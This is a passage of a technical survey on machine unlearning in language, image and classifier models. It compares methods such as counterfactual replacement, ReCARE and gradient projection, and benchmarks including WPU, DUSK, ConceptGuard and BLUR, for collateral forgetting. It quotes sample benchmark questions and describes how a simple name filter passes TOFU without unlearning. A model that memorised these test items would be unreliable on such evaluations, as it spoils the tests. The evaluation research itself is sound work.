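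Their benchmark, WPU, has 100 such people, with each person's Wikipedia page as the forget text. It also has 1,826 questions about entities whose pages are linked to the target's page, so it tests co-occurring concepts fairly directly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method kept high scores on retained knowledge without using any retain examples, though they were lower than the original model's. Gradient ascent and NPO used the pages of 100 other people as extra training data, but gave much worse answers about the forgotten people. GPT-4 rated the quality of those answers at 0.86 out of 1 for the full method, 0.16 for NPO and 0.01 for gradient ascent.

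One target was Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Italian historian and poet. A retain question asked which industries helped the town of Montevarchi grow under the Medici, and the correct answer was agricultural trade, wool and silk. After unlearning with the full method, the model answered textiles, particularly wool and silk. With only one replacement name, it answered wine. After gradient ascent, it repeated a nonsense word, and after NPO, it confused the town with Montepulciano. This case may be harder than a typical one because the name "Montevarchi" contains the target's surname.

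Liu and colleagues also tested the method on TOFU, where they could compare it with a retrained model. On the largest forget set, using one replacement name matched the retrained model more closely than averaging over many names. Averaging makes the probabilities flatter than those of a model never trained on the facts. Using few names is therefore better for imitating retraining, but averaging over many is better if the developer wants the model to answer that it doesn't know.

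The method needs a replacement for the target. For books, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for titles with similar meanings, such as *Slate Tales* for *Shale Stories*, so that the teacher would keep whatever anyone could guess from the title. It's less clear what a developer could substitute for a whole subject such as virology.

Later methods also train models on alternative content. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes growing interest in this approach and cites two examples. AltPO (2025) trains a model to prefer alternative answers to the original ones, and CiPO (2026) applies counterfactual unlearning to reasoning models.

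### Starting from the harmless concepts in an image

An image generator can also learn an output that keeps the co-occurring concepts. Kim and colleagues do this in ReCARE, an erasure method that uses their CARE-set, the list of harmless words taken from pictures of the target. ReCARE adds an erase loss to a retain loss multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, which they set to 1. The retain loss is

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,E)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,E)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

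Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that a model predicts in the image $z_t$ at step $t$, $\theta^*$ is the frozen original model and $\theta$ is the copy being trained. The prompts $E$, such as "A photo of stars", are made from words in the CARE-set. The loss is zero when the copy makes the same predictions as the original for these prompts.

The erase loss also uses the CARE-set, written $\mathcal{D}$:

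$$L_{\text{erase}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\mathcal{D})-\epsilon_{\text{erase}})-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,H)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

$H$ contains the target's name and learned inputs that have the same effect as the name, and $\epsilon_{\text{erase}}$ is an average direction that represents the target. The expression in the inner brackets, called the *CARE-aligned reference*, is what the copy should predict when prompted for the target. It is the original model's prediction for the harmless concepts minus the target's direction.

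To see how this differs from ESD, describe each prediction with two invented numbers, one for how strongly it pushes the picture towards a person and one for how strongly it pushes it towards nudity. Let the empty prompt be (0, 0), the harmless words (1, 0) and the target's direction (1, 1), because pictures of nudity also contain people. ESD starts from the empty prompt, so with a multiple of 1 its reference is

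$$(0,0)-(1,1)=(-1,-1)$$

which pushes the picture away from people as well as nudity. ReCARE's reference is

$$(1,0)-(1,1)=(0,-1)$$

which pushes away from nudity and is neutral about people. It's still not (1, 0), a person without nudity, which is roughly what a model ignorant only of nudity should draw for "A nude person".

After ReCARE removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model's CARE score for "person" was close to the original model's 0.97. The score is the share of images in which CLIP ranks the harmless concept above 80 unrelated words. Refining the CARE-set slightly raised this score, but it mainly improved forgetting. With the refined set, attempts to bring nudity back succeeded for only 11% of images. The table shows how much each step of the refinement contributed.

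| Refinement of the CARE-set | CARE score for "person" |
|---|---|
| Full refinement | 0.94 |
| Without pruning inside clusters | 0.93 |
| Without dropping the nearest and farthest clusters | 0.90 |
| No refinement | 0.88 |

Dropping whole clusters seems to matter more than pruning words inside them. ReCARE takes its procedure for finding the target's direction from STEREO, which scored 0.11, far below even the unrefined version, so the harmless words probably make a large difference.

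The ablation doesn't show whether the retain loss or the CARE-aligned reference contributes more to the CARE score, because every version used both. When Kim and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss, the score was 0.88 at a weight of 0.5, 0.85 at 0.75, 0.94 at 1, 0.92 at 1.25 and 0.82 at 1.5. If the retain loss were mainly responsible, the score should rise with the weight, but it was lowest at the highest weight. This suggests that the reference contributes, though differences between training runs might explain some of the pattern. Running ReCARE without the retain loss, and then with the empty prompt in place of the CARE-set in the erase loss, would show directly which contributes more.

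### Forgetting first and repairing related examples afterwards

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* takes almost the opposite approach, for classifiers. Its method pushes the model away from the correct labels on the forget set without specifying a replacement, then restores the model's performance on the harmless examples where this reduced it.

The method divides the retain set into *adjacent* examples, which are closely related to the forget set, and *remote* examples, which are not. In one experiment, a classifier sorts the 100 kinds of picture in CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes and must forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish are adjacent, and the remaining 95 kinds of picture are remote.

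The first stage raises the loss on the forget set, $L_f$, while holding the loss on remote examples near its original value. If $\Delta$ is the change in the remote loss since the start, the model minimises

$$-L_f(\theta)+\lambda\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2$$

where $\mu$ is a constant. After each step, the method adds $\mu\Delta$ to $\lambda$. If the remote loss has risen, $\lambda$ grows and later steps protect the remote examples more strongly, so the developer doesn't have to find the right balance by trial and error. The loss leaves out the adjacent examples to avoid interfering with forgetting, so the model usually gets worse at classifying them.

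The second stage restores the model's performance on the adjacent examples with *gradient projection*. If a model had only two parameters, every possible setting would be a point on a map. Suppose the loss on the forget set changes when you move north or south but not east or west. The best step for the adjacent examples is 3 metres east and 4 metres south, but moving south would undo some of the forgetting. Projection removes the southward part and leaves a step of 3 metres east. This helps the adjacent examples less than the full step would, but the loss on the forget set stays the same. If the best step were due south, projection would remove all of it.

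The real method protects the remote loss as well as the forget loss. On a flat map, two protected directions would normally rule out every step, but a neural network has millions of parameters and therefore many other directions to move in. If $g$ is the gradient of the adjacent loss and $V$ is the space spanned by the gradients of the two protected losses, each step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(g-\mathrm{Proj}_V\,g\big)$$

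Here $\mathrm{Proj}_V\,g$ is the part of the gradient that lies in $V$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The protected losses stay only approximately constant, and the approximation improves with smaller steps.

Projection alone is not enough, because it preserves only the average loss on the forget set. Suppose four forget examples each have a loss of 5 after the first stage. If their losses become 0.1, 0.1, 9.9 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model classifies two of them correctly again. The researchers saw this in a real classifier, where accuracy on the forget set rose steadily while its average loss hardly changed.

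They therefore also limit how far the distribution of losses can move, using the *Wasserstein-2 distance*. To calculate it for $N$ examples, sort the losses from the end of the first stage as $\bar a_1,\dots,\bar a_N$ and the current losses as $\bar b_1,\dots,\bar b_N$, then compare them in order:

$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar a_i-\bar b_i)^2}$$

In the example with four losses, every difference is 4.9, so the distance is also 4.9 even though the average hasn't changed. The second stage replaces the forget loss with $(1-\alpha)L_f+\alpha W_2^2$ when it calculates the protected directions, with $\alpha=0.5$ in the experiments.

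The paper proves that this limits how much of the forget set the model can relearn. With $\alpha=0.5$ and almost no change in the protected quantity, accuracy on the forget set is at most about $1/(m-\ln n)^2$. Here $n$ is the number of classes and $m$ is the lowest loss on any forget example after the first stage, which must be greater than $\ln n$. For 20 classes, the limit is about 4% if $m=8$ but 25% if $m=5$. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the first stage raises the loss on *every* forget example to a high level.

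The table gives test accuracy before and after unlearning in the main experiments.

| What the model should forget | Forget set | Adjacent examples | Remote examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish, among fish | 90.0% → 2.3% | 80.0% → 78.2% | 85.3% → 81.1% |
| Dogs, among mammals | 89.4% → 3.1% | 95.0% → 91.3% | 93.3% → 88.9% |
| Wrong labels on toxic sentences about LGBTQ people | 78.1% → 14.3% | 95.5% → 85.9% | 85.6% → 85.2% |
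| Faces of older people without glasses, within one class | 81.4% → 25.5% | 89.9% → 75.1% | 90.8% → 92.4% |

The results for fish compare well with those of other methods. DELETE, which forgot aquarium fish slightly more completely, left the model with only 2.8% accuracy on the other fish, and SalUn left it with 34.9%. The Wasserstein-2 term reduced training accuracy on the forget set from 18.9% to 0%, but it also reduced test accuracy on the other fish from 87.0% to 78.2%.

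The case of the toxic sentences is the closest to co-occurrence. The researchers first trained a classifier on data that wrongly labelled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to remove the effect of those labels. Accuracy on the adjacent examples, which were harmless sentences about LGBTQ people, fell by almost 10 points, so the repair was much less complete than in the fish case.

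Pushing accuracy as low as possible makes sense for wrong labels, but it isn't always the right goal. A model trained on the other four kinds of fish, but never on aquarium fish, would probably still recognise many aquarium fish as fish, so an accuracy of 2.3% is probably well below that of the retrained reference. The paper's stated aim is to reduce performance on the forget set as far as possible, not to imitate retraining. A developer responding to a privacy request may prefer to match the retrained reference, and would then need to stop the first stage earlier or choose a different target.

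### The cost of training on invented facts

Replacing the truth with something else can also do more damage than suppressing it. Ye and colleagues studied *counterfactual tuning*, which trains a language model on invented facts about the target. They made two models forget well-known people from RWKU and defined the *retain cost* as the fall in accuracy on harmless questions divided by the fall on forget questions. The first two numeric columns show the retain cost, and the last two show Mistral-7B's accuracy after unlearning. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 79.9% on forget questions and 82.5% on harmless ones.

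| Method | Retain cost, Llama-3-8B | Retain cost, Mistral-7B | Forget questions, Mistral-7B | Harmless questions, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 26.3% | 58.4% |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 45.4% | 65.0% |
| Training to refuse | 0.44 | 0.50 | 29.8% | 57.4% |
| Preference training towards refusal | 0.54 | 0.58 | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| AltPO, towards alternative answers | 0.61 | 0.71 | 28.1% | 45.5% |
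| Preference training towards invented passages | 0.92 | 0.91 | 30.0% | 37.1% |
| Training on invented passages | 1.30 | 1.60 | 65.1% | 59.0% |

The highest costs partly reflect weak forgetting. Training on invented passages lowered accuracy on Mistral's forget questions by only 14.7 points, and the cost is a ratio that grows as this drop shrinks. But four methods reached a similar level of forgetting on Mistral, between 26% and 30%, and they still differed on harmless questions. Gradient ascent and refusal training kept 57% to 58%, while the two counterfactual methods kept only 37% to 46%. The difference in this experiment is therefore not only a result of how Ye and colleagues define the cost.

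Ye and colleagues argue that contradictions between the invented facts disturb the parameters more than necessary and so damage unrelated knowledge. If a developer generates each passage independently, Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one and in London in another, and training on the two passages pulls the parameters in different directions. They found that the gradients pointed in partly opposite directions for nearly half of the pairs of invented passages, but for fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages.

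The proposed repair is to invent one consistent life for each person. A language model first extracts facts such as the person's birthplace and education, then changes them together, so that a birthplace in Beijing is paired with China. It writes 500 passages from the resulting profile, and a program rejects any that don't match it. This removed almost all of the opposing gradients.

The results of unlearning with the repaired passages support the explanation less well. Forgetting improved, with accuracy on forget questions falling from 48.8% to 37.6%, but accuracy on harmless questions barely changed, from 57.2% with the original passages to 56.6% with the repaired ones. The retain cost, calculated using the original Llama model's scores, falls from about 0.80 to 0.65, entirely because the model forgets more. It is still about twice as high as for gradient ascent or NPO. Contradictions seem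 to make forgetting less effective, but something else must cause most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

Ye and colleagues also found that the models became more likely to give false information on unrelated subjects, which they call *hallucination spillover*. On HaluEval, a test of how often models hallucinate, the original Llama model scored 0.708, where higher is better. It scored 0.657 after gradient ascent and 0.662 after NPO, but between 0.382 and 0.454 after the three counterfactual methods. The difference was less consistent on Mistral, which scored 0.706 after training on invented passages and 0.715 after preference training towards refusal. They suggest that repeatedly training a model to state falsehoods teaches it to make things up more generally. They don't report HaluEval scores for the repaired passages.

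How far this criticism applies to the earlier methods depends on what each one trains the model to produce. Ye and colleagues list the original Who's Harry Potter among the methods likely to create contradictions, but they didn't test it or the later version by Liu and colleagues. The 20 replacement people in the later version have contradictory lives, but the model trains on the average of those lives. This average gives a small probability to each of many towns, rather than a high probability to Beijing in one passage and London in the next. Training on each life separately would give the same average gradient, so averaging makes training steadier without changing its result. Averaging also makes responses such as "I don't know" more likely, which should reduce how often the model invents facts.

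The version with one replacement name looks more vulnerable. It described Varchi as a Swiss-Italian physician, and its answer about wine in Montevarchi could be a small case of spillover, although one answer proves little. Liu and colleagues excluded celebrities from their tests, while Ye and colleagues tested only well-known people, whose facts have more connections to other knowledge. A fair test would run the averaged-name method on RWKU and measure both the loss of retained knowledge and hallucinations.

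The criticism applies less to the other two methods. ReCARE trains an image generator on the original model's predictions rather than on false statements, and its retain loss directly protects the harmless concepts. The two-stage method for classifiers uses no invented replacement. The gradients from its forget set and adjacent examples do oppose each other, but projection handles this.

To make a language model forget a named target, averaging over many replacement names is therefore better than training on invented passages. A developer who does use invented passages should base them all on one consistent profile, because this improved forgetting with almost no change in retention. With either method, the developer should add retain examples and ask the finished model questions on unrelated subjects to see whether it has started making up answers.

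## Testing whether the co-occurring concept survives

After unlearning, a developer needs to check every concept listed as at risk. The usual quality scores for image generators are not enough. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier evaluations for focusing on target removal and image quality while neglecting wider side effects.

### Why general quality scores miss one lost concept

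*Fréchet inception distance* (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a set of real photographs, using the average and spread of features from an image classifier. A lower score is better. FID is calculated without the prompts, so a model that draws an empty sky whenever someone asks for stars can still get a low score if the sky looks real.

The *CLIP score* is the average similarity, as measured by CLIP, between each image and the caption used as its prompt. Higher is better. Averaging can hide the loss of a concept that few captions mention. If 300 of 30,000 captions mention stars, and the similarity for those captions falls from 0.31 to 0.20 because the stars are gone, the overall score falls by only 0.0011, which is easy to miss.

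Kim and colleagues calculated both scores on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When they used a method called MACE to erase Van Gogh's style, the FID improved from the original model's 14.12 to 12.60, but only 5% of the images for prompts about stars passed a test for stars. The CLIP score fell from 0.3136 to 0.2862, but such a drop doesn't identify the missing concept. After erasing nudity, AdvUnlearn and MACE had nearly the same CLIP score (0.2925 and 0.2931), but 36% of AdvUnlearn's images passed the test for a person, compared with 95% of MACE's.

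### The CARE score, step by step

The test in these examples is the *CARE score*, which checks one harmless concept at a time:

1. Choose a harmless concept that occurs with the target, such as "person" for nudity.
2. Write prompts that ask for this concept without the target, such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait" or "a calm depiction of stars".
3. Generate images from these prompts with the unlearned model.
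4. Use CLIP to compare each image with 81 candidate words: the harmless concept and 80 unrelated object names from COCO.
5. Count the share of images for which the harmless concept ranks first.

As a formula, with $S$ images $x_1,\dots,x_S$, harmless concept $w^\star$ and unrelated words $O$:

$$\text{CARE}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s,w^\star)=\max_{w\in\{w^\star\}\cup O}\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s,w)\Big]$$

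The bracket is 1 if the harmless concept has the highest similarity and 0 otherwise. Random ranking would give a score of about 0.01.

Here is the count for five invented images from the prompt "a person depicted in upright side portrait":

| Image | Similarity to "person" | Best of the other 80 words | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear portrait | 0.27 | bench, 0.19 | Yes |
| A woman under an umbrella | 0.24 | umbrella, 0.22 | Yes |
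| An empty armchair | 0.18 | chair, 0.26 | No |
| A smeared, barely human figure | 0.20 | teddy bear, 0.21 | No |
| A man in a suit | 0.24 | tie, 0.25 | No |

The score is 2/5, or 0.4. A human viewer might count four people, because the smeared figure is still a person and the man in the suit is clear. The score can also be too high. None of COCO's object names describes a night sky, so a picture of a dark sky without stars might still match "stars" better than "toaster".

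Anyone applying the score to a word like "woman" should also check the list of 80 for related concepts, because COCO's standard labels include "person".

### Results for nudity, Van Gogh and the tench

The table gives the CARE score after each erasure, for the one concept that Kim and colleagues chose for each target.

| Model | "person" after erasing nudity | "stars" after erasing Van Gogh | "freshwater" after erasing the tench |
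|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | not reported |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A method's result for one target is a poor guide to its result for another, so developers can't rely on a published score for a different target. MACE kept people almost perfectly but lost nearly all the stars, while AdvUnlearn did much better with stars than with people.

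The CARE score also has to be read alongside a measure of forgetting. The unlearning method FMN scored 0.95 for "freshwater", but when the prompt asked for a tench, a classifier still found one in 92.6% of images, compared with 96.8% for the original model. SalUn scored 0.96 and produced no tench on request, but a learned input brought the tench back in 91.6% of images. The same attack brought it back in 0.4% of images for ReCARE, the only method in the comparison that did very well on both measures.

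ReCARE has an advantage in this test, however, because "person", "stars" and "freshwater" are all in the CARE-set used to train it. The test prompts are worded differently from the training prompts, but the concepts are the same. A harder test would leave some harmless words out of the CARE-set and check whether those concepts survive.

### How far to trust the score

Kim and colleagues compared the CARE score with the judgements of people who recorded whether the concept was in each image. Across three concepts and five models, the correlation was 0.905, which is strong but based on only 15 pairs of numbers. It shows that the two measures rise and fall together, though they may still disagree on individual images. The main exception was STEREO on "person", where viewers saw degraded figures that CLIP mostly failed to recognise. The 0.11 in the table therefore doesn't mean that 89% of the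 images had nobody in them.

The main results use only one concept per target. For nudity, Kim and colleagues also tested ten concepts from the CARE-set, and the choice turns out to matter a lot:

| Method | "person" | Lowest of the ten | Highest of the ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.91, "model" | 0.99, "venus" | 0.95 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.40, "mistress" | 0.94, "woman" | 0.81 |
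| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.04, "mistress" | 0.87, "lady" | 0.48 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.11, "person" | 0.55, "girl" | 0.31 |

If Kim and colleagues had chosen "lady" for the main test, AdvUnlearn would have looked better than AGE, which scored 0.78 on that word. STEREO did worse on "person" than on any other concept. The four methods rank in the same order on "person" as on the averages, so testing that one concept gave the right ranking but a misleading idea of how much damage some of the methods did. For Van Gogh, the only extra tests combined stars with the moon, mountains or a seascape. ReCARE scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on these, and there are no figures for other methods.

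#### Replacing CLIP with another model

A score that depends on CLIP could reflect CLIP's own peculiarities. Kim and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores for "person" with SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. They write that the order of the methods stayed consistent and that AdvUnlearn was still among the weakest. Their figures contradict this:

| Model | CARE score with CLIP | CARE score with SigLIP |
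|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| MACE | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| RECE | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.80 |

AdvUnlearn has the highest SigLIP score of all 11 models, well above the original model's. The conference paper and Kim and colleagues' later preprint both give this figure. It may be a misprint for 0.08, which would fit the text, but even with that correction the results would only partly support the claim. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the CLIP and SigLIP scores is about 0.26 with the printed figure and about 0.66 with 0.08. Large disagreements remain even with the higher correlation. For example, RECE does much better than STEREO with CLIP but slightly worse with SigLIP.

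SigLIP also failed to rank "person" first for more than half of the original model's images, so it may be unsuited to this test. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that the score is independent of the matching model. The support for the CARE score comes from the human judgements. A developer who uses a different matching model should score the original generator with it first, and look at a sample of the images.

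#### Figures that differ between tables

Some CARE scores for "person" also differ between tables. RECE and UCE both score 0.83 in the main comparison, but in the SigLIP comparison their CLIP-based scores are 0.96 and 0.91. AGE scores 0.79 in most places but 0.56 in a table of training times. The 0.56 is probably a copying error, since it equals AGE's value on a different measure in the main comparison. The other differences could come from separate sets of generated images, but Kim and colleagues don't explain them.

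The largest unexplained difference is 0.13, so a gap of that size between two methods is weak evidence that they differ. The finding that some methods badly damage "person" doesn't depend on the doubtful figures, since the scores of 0.36 for AdvUnlearn and 0.11 for STEREO are the same wherever they appear and are far below the original. The claim that ReCARE preserves the concept best is weaker, because MACE, SPM and FMN score slightly higher on "person" alone, even in the main comparison.

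ReCARE's stronger claim is to the best overall balance, which Kim and colleagues measure with a combined score called RATIO. They convert resistance to attack, the CLIP score and the CARE score to a scale from 0 to 1, giving $D$, $U$ and $C$, and take

$$\text{RATIO}=\frac{DU+UC+CD}{3}$$

For erasing nudity with SPM, the published figures are $D=0.62$, $U=0.89$ and $C=0.96$, so RATIO should be about 0.67. The published RATIO is 0.30, which is SPM's value for tench. The nudity values for FMN, UCE, MACE and RECE also match those methods' values for other targets rather than the results of the formula. With the values recalculated, ReCARE still comes first with 0.76, but its lead is much smaller than in the published results, where the next-best method scored 0.56.

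None of these tests distinguishes damage due to co-occurrence from general damage. To do that, a developer also needs matched control concepts. *Erasing More than Intended?* introduces EraseBench, a broader benchmark that covers visually similar concepts, semantically related concepts and "binomials", which are conventional pairs such as salt and pepper. Of the three, binomials are the closest to co-occurring concepts.

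### Facts that other documents also support

Language models need a different kind of test, because a harmless fact can appear in a document that the model must forget. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this case. In its example, a newspaper article describes an earthquake that Wikipedia also covers. If a developer makes the model unlearn the article, the model should lose the newspaper's wording and anything that only the newspaper reported, but keep the basic facts of the earthquake.

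The benchmark has 120 invented professors, with 20 facts about each. Five documents describe them in different styles, such as a career timeline, an interview and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has another 12 who appear nowhere else. The timeline is the forget set and the other four documents are the retain set. Of the 72 professors in the timeline, the model should therefore forget the 12 who appear only there and keep the other 60.

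Jeung and colleagues use seven measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | Whether the model can continue the forgotten document in its original words |
| Unique forget knowledge | Facts that only the forgotten document states |
| Shared knowledge | Facts that all five documents state |
| Unique retain knowledge | Facts that only one of the other documents states |
| Downstream capability | Average result on six general tests |
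| Privacy leakage | Whether the model's probabilities distinguish the forgotten document from unseen text more or less than a retrained model's do |
| Retain deviation | The same comparison for the retain set |

Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents, then ran nine versions of existing unlearning methods. Because the professors are invented, they could also retrain a reference model on the retain set alone. The table shows the main results from their 2025 preprint. The first three columns give scores out of 100 for how closely the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

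| Model | Facts to forget | Shared facts | Other retained facts | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with retain training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
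| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

TAU applies gradient ascent to the passages the model has memorised best and then subtracts a task vector. The other two versions combine gradient ascent or NPO with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set, and they gave similar results.

The retrained reference loses only 0.3 points on shared facts, while gradient ascent loses 47.9, so nearly all of that loss is collateral forgetting. As with FID, the general scores barely reflect it. Relative to the retrained model, the average on the six general tests fell by at most 12%, while shared knowledge fell by 25% to 66%.

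No method came close to removing the facts it was supposed to remove while keeping the shared ones. RMU and NPO kept the most shared facts, but they also kept many that they were supposed to remove. TAU didn't distinguish between the two sets and reduced the model's score on each to about a third of the original.

The loss in the third column is partly a result of the design, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass in which that score fell below 70. Comparing the second and third columns is more informative. Relative to the retrained model, scores on shared facts fell further than scores on other retained facts in eight of the nine versions, for example by 37% against 19% with task vectors. With RMU the two falls were about equal. Scores on shared facts fell further even though each shared fact appears four times in the retain set, probably because the forget loss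 acts directly on those facts, as it did on the harmless concept in the three-weight model.

The stopping rule also makes it hard to rank the methods. Some runs stopped just below 70 and others near 50, because a single pass could cause a large drop. NPO seems to protect shared facts better without retain training than with it, but the version without it had also forgotten less when it stopped.

DUSK is easier in one way than many real cases. Each professor is either entirely shared or entirely unique, so a developer who could identify the 12 unique professors might put only their profiles in the forget set. That would be sensible to try when a request concerns facts, but it wouldn't satisfy a copyright request, which also covers the document's wording of the shared facts.

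### Harmful and harmless uses of one subject

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests whether a model can unlearn the harmful uses of a subject while keeping the harmless ones. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of examples on 68 subjects, including cybersecurity, disinformation and social engineering. In a pair on social engineering, the harmful example might help someone trick an employee into revealing a password, and the harmless one might explain how to train staff to notice the trick.

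Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves of every pair, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful halves, using the harmless halves as the retain set. GPT-5.4 scored the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. *Contextual separation* is the helpfulness score on harmless questions minus the harmfulness score on harmful ones. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
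|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless halves only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The last row, a model that never saw the harmful examples, serves as the retrained reference. The RMU model scored 0.07 lower in helpfulness than the model before unlearning, but 0.15 lower than the reference, because training without the harmful examples makes the model *more* helpful. A developer who compared the RMU model only with the model before unlearning would have missed about half of the collateral forgetting.

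Separation alone can be misleading, since a model that answers everything and one that answers nothing both score about zero. On the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-3B, gradient ascent gave a separation of 0.01, with harmfulness at 0.07 and helpfulness at 0.08. Helpfulness is therefore the first score to check when testing whether the harmless uses survived.

The subjects that separated well also differed between models. Automation was among the three best-separated subjects for three of the four methods on Qwen-2.5-3B, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. This is another reason to test each subject on the model a developer plans to release.

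The exact figures should be read with some caution. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model might separate them by style. Kale and Harris also used the same untuned settings throughout, and they describe the results as averages over three runs in one place and as single runs in another. The gap between RMU and the reference is too large for these problems to explain, but they might explain the smaller differences between RMU, SimNPO and UNDIAL.

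## Testing whether the forgotten term disrupts unrelated answers

Two simple tests look for disruption by the forgotten term, which general knowledge tests can easily miss because they rarely mention the target.

The *inserted-term test* puts a forgotten term where it should make no difference. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) include this test in BLUR, their unlearning benchmark. One example, for a model that should have forgotten hazardous biology, is a multiple-choice algebra question about the degree of the field extension $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)$ over $\mathbb{Q}$. The options were 0, 4, 2 and 6, and the correct answer is 4. Hu and colleagues replaced the option 2 with "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme. If anything, this makes the question easier, because one wrong option is now obviously wrong.

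The *combined-query test* puts a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Position* with TOFU's invented authors. They first asked for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952, whom the model should have forgotten, and then for the name of one born in Accra in 1953, whom it should remember. The correct answers are Nikolai Abilov and Adwoa Ampomah.

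| Model | Answer about the forgotten author | Answer about the remembered author |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | No name, and an invented career in historical fiction | Adwoa Ampomah |
| Preference training towards refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| ECO | Nikolai Abilov | Adwoa Ampomah |

ECO trains a classifier to recognise forget questions and corrupts the model's input when it finds one. Here the classifier missed the forget question, so the model revealed the forgotten name. The model trained to refuse withheld the name it should have given.

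### Why separate scores miss the problem

Most unlearning benchmarks score forget questions and retain questions separately. Thaker and colleagues point out that a model can do well on both just by telling the two kinds of question apart. They wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and refuses if it finds one. On TOFU, the filter refused at least 99.7% of the forget questions and never blocked a retain question, although the model behind it had unlearned nothing.

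Sorting can also depend on an incidental feature of the test. On WMDP, ECO's classifier relied on the word "college" in the line that introduces each question. Without that line, it sorted only 37% of the questions correctly.

A combined query belongs to both the forget and retain groups, so sorting queries into those groups doesn't help. Thaker and colleagues found that models using preference training or ECO answered retain questions well when these were asked alone, but much worse when a forget question was asked with them. The model trained with gradient ascent was less accurate on retain questions alone, but its score hardly changed when a forget question was added. A developer who looked only at the separate scores would have missed this stability.

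### Two questions in one prompt

BLUR extends the combined-query test to four unlearning tasks. It has 400 pairs of questions for TOFU and 200 for the Harry Potter books. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones and paired them with questions on college subjects such as astronomy and sociology. For RWKU, they paired questions about famous people with questions on unrelated topics such as car brands. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained material, and an older method called SCRUB.

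The score is *ROUGE-L recall*, the share of the original model's answer that reappears in the same order in the unlearned model's answer. If the original answer has 20 words and 6 of them reappear in order, the score is 0.3. The table gives the range across the five methods.

| Subject | Retain question alone | With a forget question | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 50% to 59% |
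| WMDP | 0.19 to 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 69% to 84% |
| RWKU | 0.19 to 0.33 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 63% to 72% |
| TOFU | 0.32 to 0.59 | 0.28 to 0.38 | 5% to 43% |

The 5% fall is for gradient ascent on TOFU, which agrees with Thaker and colleagues' result.

Part of the fall in BLUR may have nothing to do with unlearning, because the original model might also answer a question differently when another question comes before it. BLUR's results don't include the original model's score on the combined queries. In one of BLUR's examples, though, the original model stated Euler's theorem one way when asked about the theorem alone and began a different version when a question about norovirus came first. Dang and colleagues included the original model in a similar test on BBC news. Its score for harmless questions was 64.2 when other harmless questions and answers came first, but 51.8 when forget questions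 and answers came first.

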